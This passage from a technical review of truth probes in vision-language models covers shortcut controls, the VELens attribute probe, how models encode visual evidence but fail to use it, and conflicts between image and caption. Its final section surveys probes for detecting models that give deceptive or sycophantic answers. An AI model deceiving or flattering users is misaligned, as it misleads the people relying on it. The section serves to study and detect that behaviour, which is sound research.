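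Headroom can shrink because the floor rises or the ceiling falls. The floor rises if nearly every question asks about an object that is almost always present, since the answer can then be guessed from the question alone. The ceiling falls if the photographs are too blurred for anyone to get the answer from them. In Garg's main experiment, on small models trained to combine the results of simulated studies, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom went from 78% to 82%. The new data contained less information, but the model still represented about the same share of it.

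### Controls to report

A study of truth probes in VLMs should report at least the following:

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Train a classifier on the question and answer without the image | It scores nearly as well as the probe |
| Position | Score each word by its place in the caption | It scores nearly as well as the probe |
| Answer word | Calculate the AUROC separately for "yes" and "no" answers | It is near or below 0.5 in either group |
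| Blank image | Rerun the same text with a uniform image and keep the labels | The AUROC stays well above 0.5 |
| Swapped image | Pair the same statement with a photograph that changes whether it is true | The probe's score hardly changes |
| Held-out datasets | Test on new images, objects and question formats | The score falls to the floor of the new dataset |

The text-only classifier should be about as powerful as the probe. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its hallucination detectors outperform probes trained on the average word vector of the question and answer. But averaging discards word order, which makes this baseline easier to beat. A stricter baseline is to run the VLM on the same text without the image and train the same kind of probe on the resulting hidden states.

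Researchers can also control for position by comparing real and hallucinated objects from similar places in their captions. A detector that depends only on position would then score about 0.5.

To keep the **answer word** from serving as a shortcut, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of text-only models, recommends breaking the link between the output symbol and its meaning. With images, the prompt could tell the model to answer "A" if there is a dog and "B" if there isn't, and swap the two letters in a random half of the questions.

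**Blank and swapped images** test different things. A grey image tests whether the probe needs a photograph at all, but the probe could fail only because the grey image produces hidden states unlike any in the training data. A swapped photograph avoids this problem and also tests whether the score moves in the right direction. If a picture of an empty park replaces one with a dog, the score for "There is a dog in the picture" should fall, and the score for "There is no dog in the picture" should rise. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports an internal score that separated real images from unrelated photographs with an AUROC of 0.968, but from black images with only 0.658, so results with one kind of substitute may not hold for another.

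The blank-image control also works for interventions. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) inserted average hidden states into VLMs to change their answers about positions. The effect was 0.156 in a Qwen model and 0.168 in a LLaVA model, but fell to within 0.04 of zero in both when the image was blank.

Training probes on shuffled labels is a useful check, but it can't replace a test for shortcuts. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) trained probes on LLaVA-NeXT with random labels and got accuracies of only 5% to 26% on tasks with several possible answers, which suggests that the probes weren't simply memorising. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any shortcut, so a probe that depends entirely on position would also score low on shuffled labels and pass the check.

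Each **held-out dataset** needs its own shortcut-only baseline, because a shortcut can be weaker in the new data. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, TruthLens's score fell from 0.91 on MSCOCO to 0.78 on Objects365. In Chen and colleagues' captions from the same model, the score from position alone fell from 0.83 to 0.73 between these datasets. Part of TruthLens's drop could therefore come from a weaker position signal, and the rest from unfamiliar objects.

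## When an answer is wrong, was the right information inside the model?

When a VLM gets an object's colour, material or shape wrong, a probe can usually find the right answer in its hidden states. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate that this was true of 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. These estimates depend on how often the probe finds evidence that isn't there, and they don't show that the models could have used what the probe found.

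### Decodable, used and believed

Suppose a photograph shows a red traffic light and the model answers "green". The information "red" is decodable if a probe can recover it from the hidden states. The model uses that information if changing it in the hidden states would change the answer. Saying that the model believes the light is red is a stronger claim, and there is no agreed test for it. We would at least expect the same information to guide answers to related questions, such as whether the cars should stop. The experiments below test whether information is decodable and sometimes whether the model uses it, but not whether the model believes it.

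Visual information can be present in a model that barely uses it. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to produce extra vectors before answering, with training that pushed the vectors to resemble the relevant part of the image. The version whose vectors resembled it most got 57.1% of the questions right on V*Bench, a test of visual search, compared with 70.2% for the basic version. Erasing or corrupting the vectors changed accuracy by at most about four percentage points, so the models answered mostly without them.

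### How VELens works

Veikherman and colleagues' probe, VELens, looks for the right answer at the image tokens. For a photograph of a yellow car and the question "What is the color of the car?", it works as follows:

1. Take the image tokens inside the region that annotators marked as the car.
2. Apply the logit lens to each of them at every layer, which ranks the whole vocabulary.
3. Find the best-ranked form of "yellow", and calculate the share of tokens for other colours that rank below it.
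4. Average this score over the region to get one number per layer.
5. Feed these numbers into a logistic regression that decides whether there is evidence for "yellow".

The method counts four forms of each word, with and without a capital letter and a leading space. With 11 colours, "yellow" is therefore compared with 40 tokens for the other colours. If its best form ranks 150th in the vocabulary and 36 of the 40 rank lower, the score is 36/40 = 0.9. Words that aren't colours don't affect the score.

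A second probe checks whether the image tokens contain evidence of the car itself. It compares "car" with the rest of the vocabulary and learns from examples inside and outside the marked region. VELens counts the evidence as encoded only if both probes detect it.

The researchers used 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset that records which attributes each object has and lacks. The questions covered 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes, and each listed all the options. The table gives the AUROC on held-out data:

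| Evidence for | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Material | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Shape | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Object, from word ranks | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Object, from attention | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Attribute and object together | 0.95 | 0.91 |

For the object, the combined scores in the last row use how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the marked region. Linear probes on the hidden states did almost as well as word ranks on Qwen's attributes (0.92, 0.94 and 0.86), but were further below word ranks on LLaVA's (0.93, 0.94 and 0.83).

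VELens tests what the model has perceived, not whether it has judged an answer to be true, so it isn't a truth probe. Because these prompts put the image first, the image tokens contain nothing about the question, and the score for "yellow" is the same whether the model answers "yellow" or "red".

### From detections to a lower bound

VELens found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors, but some of these detections may be false. To allow for this, the researchers added noise to the object in each photograph and ran the probe again. The noise was weak enough for a person to still recognise the object. They then used the following bound, where μ is the true share of errors with the evidence encoded:

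μ ≥ 1 − (share of errors without a detection) / (share without a detection after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the first share is 15.6%. The published lower bound of 77.5% implies that the second is about 69%. Out of 1,000 errors, the calculation is:

- The probe finds no evidence in 156.
- Suppose the model really lacks the evidence in *A* of them, and the probe correctly finds nothing in at least 69.3% of those.
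- Then 0.693 × *A* can't exceed 156, so *A* is at most 225.
- The evidence was therefore present in at least 775, or 77.5%.

For Qwen, the probe found no evidence in 30.0% of the errors. The published bound of 61.0% implies that this share rose to about 77% with noise.

An upper bound comes from the reverse test, which uses photographs with everything except the object blurred. LLaVA's detection rate on these was 88.8%, so at most 84.4/88.8, or about 95%, of its errors had the evidence encoded. The paper also gives LLaVA's detection rate on the original photographs as 86.5%, without explaining the difference from 84.4%.

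### Is the assumption safe?

The lower bound assumes that the probe detects evidence no more often when the model lacks it than when the object is noisy. This is plausible, because the noisy object is still recognisable and some of the remaining detections are probably correct. With stronger noise (90%), the detection rate fell to 10.4%, which would raise LLaVA's lower bound to about 83%.

But noise may also remove clues that would mislead the probe in an ordinary photograph. Suppose the image tokens represent a fire engine but not its colour. The probe might still detect "red" there because fire engines are usually red. Heavy noise hides the fire engine too, so it would make such false detections seem rarer than they are. The noise could also produce unusual hidden states in which the probe detects nothing for unrelated reasons.

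The next table shows how the lower bound depends on the false detection rate, the share of errors without encoded evidence in which the probe still finds some:

| False detection rate | Lower bound, LLaVA | Lower bound, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 67% |
| 30% | 78% | 57% |
| 50% | 69% | 40% |
| 70% | 48% | 0% |

The conclusion that the model encoded the evidence in most of its errors is fairly secure for LLaVA, since it holds if the false-detection rate is below about 69%. For Qwen, the rate must be below 40%. On development data, the attribute probes were 81% to 91% accurate for LLaVA and 78% to 87% for Qwen, so the false-detection rate was probably well below these limits on ordinary examples. It could be higher among the models' errors, which may involve more ambiguous objects.

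Some answers marked wrong may not be real errors. To shorten the list of options, the researchers merged similar labels, and "octagonal" became "triangular". If a stop sign has this label, a model that calls it "round" is marked wrong. A probe trained on the same labels might learn to accept "triangular", and the case would then count as one where the model had the right information but failed to use it.

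The estimate also checks only the right answer. The image tokens at a traffic light might support both "red" and "green", and the model's error would then come from ambiguous evidence rather than unused evidence. Running the probe on the model's wrong answers as well would show how often this happens.

Evidence can also appear too late for the model to use. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence of colours and objects rose sharply near the last layers, but no other token can attend to an image token's state after the final layer. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, the study of diagrams, erasing informative image states at layer 35 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B did practically no more damage than erasing random ones. The late evidence that VELens finds must come from information in earlier layers, but that information may not have been in a form the model could use to answer.

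### Directing attention to the object

To test whether the models could make better use of the evidence, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from text tokens to the object's region. In every layer and head, they added 2 to the region's attention scores before the softmax. This multiplied the attention weight of each image token in the region by about 7.4 relative to tokens outside it.

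The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found the evidence, compared with 12% of the others. It also made 4.7% of the right answers wrong. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong, so if these rates apply to it, the change would correct about 91 answers in every 1,000 and make about 29 wrong.

The difference between 25.2% and 12% suggests that VELens identifies errors that are easier to correct. But those errors may be easier to correct because they involve larger or clearer objects. Three quarters of them remained even with the extra attention, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have used the evidence in most cases. The method also requires the object's location, which came from annotations in the experiment. These aren't available for a new photograph.

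Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, avoided this problem by using the model's own attention. They found that deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong. Masking the image to highlight that part improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. The study measured attention and answers, so "believing" is a figure of speech. A model can also attend to the right place without extracting the right information, as PaliGemma's error about the dog's collar showed.

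### Tasks the vision encoder can solve

The same gap between the information in a model and its answers appears in tasks that don't depend on naming a colour or material. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks. The main models combined Vicuna 1.5 with one of four encoders, which stayed unchanged during training, so any information in the original encoder was also in the VLM's copy.

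For matching tasks, the researchers compared the encoder's patch vectors directly. Given a dot in one image and four labelled dots in another, for example, they chose the dot whose vector was most similar. For depth, they trained a small decoder on the encoder's output. The table gives the results for CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5:

| Task | Guessing | CLIP alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
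|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer? | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Which image has the same art style? | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Which dot marks the same point in the scene? | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Which dot marks the same part of a similar object? | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Which dot marks a part with the same function? | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Which image shows a different object? | 25% to 33% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

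CLIP alone did better than the VLM on every task, and on most tasks the VLM did little better with the real image than with a blank one. The same was true with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. DINOv2 alone identified the same point in two images 81.9% of the time, while the VLM built on it did so only 17.0% of the time.

The comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because the researchers' method was given the dots' locations and programmed to compare them, whereas the VLM had to find the dots, read their labels and work out what to compare. The results therefore show that the necessary visual information was available, but they don't show that the VLM had worked out the answer.

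Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurred. The same comparisons still worked on the image tokens after the connecting network and through most of the language model, so the information was still present at those stages. Inserting up to ten trainable vectors into the prompt helped only slightly, which suggests that the wording of the questions wasn't the main problem.

Finally, they fine-tuned each of the three components separately on 5,000 examples per task, changing 16.7 million parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model generally helped most. It also reduced the models' bias towards certain answer letters. On the task of finding the same point, 49% of the original answers would have had to change for each letter to appear as often as it should. This figure was 12% after fine-tuning the language model, 36% after fine-tuning the connecting network and 50% after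 fine-tuning the vision encoder.

These results suggest that the language model is the main bottleneck, but fine-tuning may have taught it a new skill rather than helped it use one it already had.

VLMs may compare objects by their names instead of their visual details. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that they do much better with things that have names, even though probes find enough information about unnamed things too. Teaching a model made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. Reliance on names could explain some of Fu and colleagues' results, because two points on a surface often have no separate names. It explains the VELens results less easily, since "red", "wood" and "round" are all common words.

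### Decodable signals in diagrams

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* used drawings of five labelled nodes with arrows between them, which allow closer control over what a model has to recognise. Qwen3-VL-8B identified a node's colour 95.5% of the time and its shape 78.4% of the time. It was right about an arrow's direction only 53.9% of the time, and about whether a path led from one node to another only 55.9% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

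The first probes were meant to read the colour of node A, but they output the colour of whatever node was in the patch, whether or not it was A. This shortcut gave 100% accuracy at some patches. The researchers fixed it by adding diagrams without a node A and training the probes to detect that case.

With the new training data, probes could still detect all the properties, including arrow direction and paths, at above-chance accuracy somewhere in the model. For most properties, accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that named the nodes. Accuracy for paths was only slightly above chance.

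The evidence that the model has information it doesn't use is weaker for arrow direction than for colours in photographs. Each test set for arrow direction contained 200 diagrams with the same layout, and the paper reports the best patch's score for each layer. With so many patches, the best one would probably score above 50% by chance. The paper's appendix also states that linear probes capture arrow direction and paths poorly.

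The researchers also tested whether the model used the signals. They replaced the hidden states at informative patches with an average state, then did the same at an equal number of random patches for comparison. At the input to the language model, replacing the informative patches lowered accuracy by 52.0 percentage points more than replacing random ones for node shape, and by 28.8 points more for arrow colour. The model therefore relied on information at those patches.

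For arrow direction and paths, the replacement made almost no difference, but the model's accuracy was already near chance and had little room to fall. We therefore can't tell whether the model had a usable signal and did not use it, or had only a weak signal.

A probe can also miss information that the model has. Qwen3-VL was 81.2% accurate on whether two nodes were connected, but probes on single patches were poor at detecting this. Replacing the patches where the probes did best lowered the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 points more than replacing random patches. The model must have had the information, perhaps spread over several patches.

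### When the image and the text disagree

In the errors described so far, no other source contradicted the image, but a false caption gives the model a competing answer. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired photographs with captions that named the wrong object, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked four VLMs either what the image showed or what the caption said.

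Accuracy fell in almost every test when the image and caption disagreed, and most wrong answers came from the source that the question hadn't asked about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often answered from the image when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL often made the opposite mistake on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images, but handled both kinds of question well on most other data.

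The researchers trained separate linear probes on the hidden states to predict the object in the image, the object in the caption, and whether the two matched. On photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard set of object images, the image and caption probes were both highly accurate after the early layers, whichever source the question asked about. The probes for whether the two matched improved more slowly and reached nearly 100% accuracy in the last layers.

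The consistency probe comes close to a truth probe, because a caption that matches the image is true. If some objects are more common than others, the probe could score above 50% from the caption alone. The researchers drew false captions evenly from all the other objects, so a caption naming a very common object would usually be true. This shortcut is unlikely to account for an accuracy of nearly 100%.

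Hua and colleagues caution that the models may not use the information about consistency, even though a probe can decode it. Their other experiments show more directly what affects the answer. The researchers grouped the hidden states into clusters without using labels and checked whether the clusters matched the images or the captions. When the last layer's clusters matched the requested source more closely than the other one, the model was usually more accurate (a correlation of 0.94). Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because states close to the output are likely to reflect the word the model is about to produce.

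The stronger evidence comes from changing single attention heads. In Qwen2.5-VL, multiplying the output of one layer-11 head by 10 improved the model's reports of both images and captions on nearly all the datasets. Other heads always favoured the image or always favoured the caption. In at least some errors, therefore, the model had the right information but selected the wrong source.

### False text with unusual images

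More recent models can also repeat false text, but the effect varies widely. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, built 998 test cases, half with ordinary photographs and half with images that defy common sense. For the unusual images, the false text described what people would normally expect. The table gives accuracy on these images for three of the methods they tested:

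| Model | Image only | Image with false text | Describe the image first, then read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 did much worse with the false text than with the image alone, but the other five models did better. The false text may not be what helped them, because the prompt with the text also included an instruction to give priority to the image. The size of the effect on GPT-5.1 depended on how the false text was worded. When GPT-4o wrote new false texts for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 68.0%.

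In the last column, the model described the image before it received the text, then a second call compared the description with the text. When Lai and Huang repeated the procedure but showed the model the text from the start, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 20.5 points to 63.7%. GPT-5.1 could therefore often get the right information from the image, but was less likely to do so when it read the false text at the same time.

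These tests measured only answers, so they don't show what the hidden states contained. Accuracy was also low with the image alone. If a model can't answer correctly without the false text, we can't assume that it encoded the image correctly when it repeats that text.

### Why this is a strong test for a truth probe

On ordinary questions, the image, the text and the model's answer usually agree, so a probe could get a high score by detecting any of them. False text separates the image from the other two. Suppose a probe scores the statement "There is a dog in the picture" in two cases where the model repeats a false caption:

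| Photograph | Caption | Model's answer | Statement | Score if the probe follows the image | Score if it follows the caption or the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | "A dog in a park" | Yes | false | low | high |
| Dog | "A park with no animals" | No | true | high | low |

Over many such cases, a probe that follows the image would have an AUROC of 1, while one that follows the caption or the model's answer would have an AUROC of 0, even if it did very well on ordinary photographs. Such a clear difference is hard to get from standard benchmarks.

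The test works only if the model has encoded the image correctly. Researchers could first ask each question without a caption and keep only the questions the model answers correctly. They could also check the image tokens with a separate probe. If the image comes first in the prompt, the false caption can't have damaged the information in the image tokens, so any change must happen at later tokens.

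A truth probe at the last token of the question, where the answer forms, would test whether the right information gets that far. If the probe's output still matches the image while the model repeats the caption, the information has reached that token. If the output matches the caption, the probe may be detecting the text, or the image information may not have reached the token. A separate probe for the object at the same token would help distinguish these explanations. Changing the hidden state along the truth probe's direction would then test whether the model uses the information.

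A test of a detector for the model's own errors should also include cases where the model receives a false caption but answers correctly. If every false caption leads to a wrong answer, the detector can succeed just by picking up disagreement between the caption and the image. In the added cases, a detector that relies only on disagreement would flag correct answers as errors.

### Is the model ever lying?

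Lying requires an aim to mislead, so a model that repeats a false caption isn't necessarily lying, even if it has encoded the image correctly. It may treat the caption as more reliable than the image, or it may have misidentified which of the two the question is about.

The easiest way to study a similar case is to instruct a model to answer falsely. No published study seems to have done this with questions about images while probing the VLM's hidden states, so the available evidence comes from text-only models.

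Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for models with more than 7 billion, and above 90% for versions trained to reason at length. The researchers also removed each direction they found and looked for another, finding about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger models. Removing a single direction would therefore probably leave plenty of information for another probe.

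The deceptive arguments defended wrong answers, so these probes may partly detect wrong or unusual arguments rather than an intention to deceive. What a probe detects also depends on the labels used to train it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would output "True" or "False" under honest and deceptive instructions. When a model follows an instruction to lie, it outputs the opposite of its honest answer, so a probe that correctly predicts the output is not tracking the truth of the statement.

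An image version could pair each question and photograph with an honest instruction and then a deceptive one, keeping only questions that the model answers correctly when told to be honest. A probe for the image's content should give the same result under both instructions, while a probe for the model's answer should reverse. A lie detector would also need examples of the model answering truthfully despite the deceptive instruction, since it could otherwise succeed by detecting the instruction. Even a detector that passed this test might miss lies the model wasn't told to tell, just as probes trained on other kinds of text failed on sycophantic lies.
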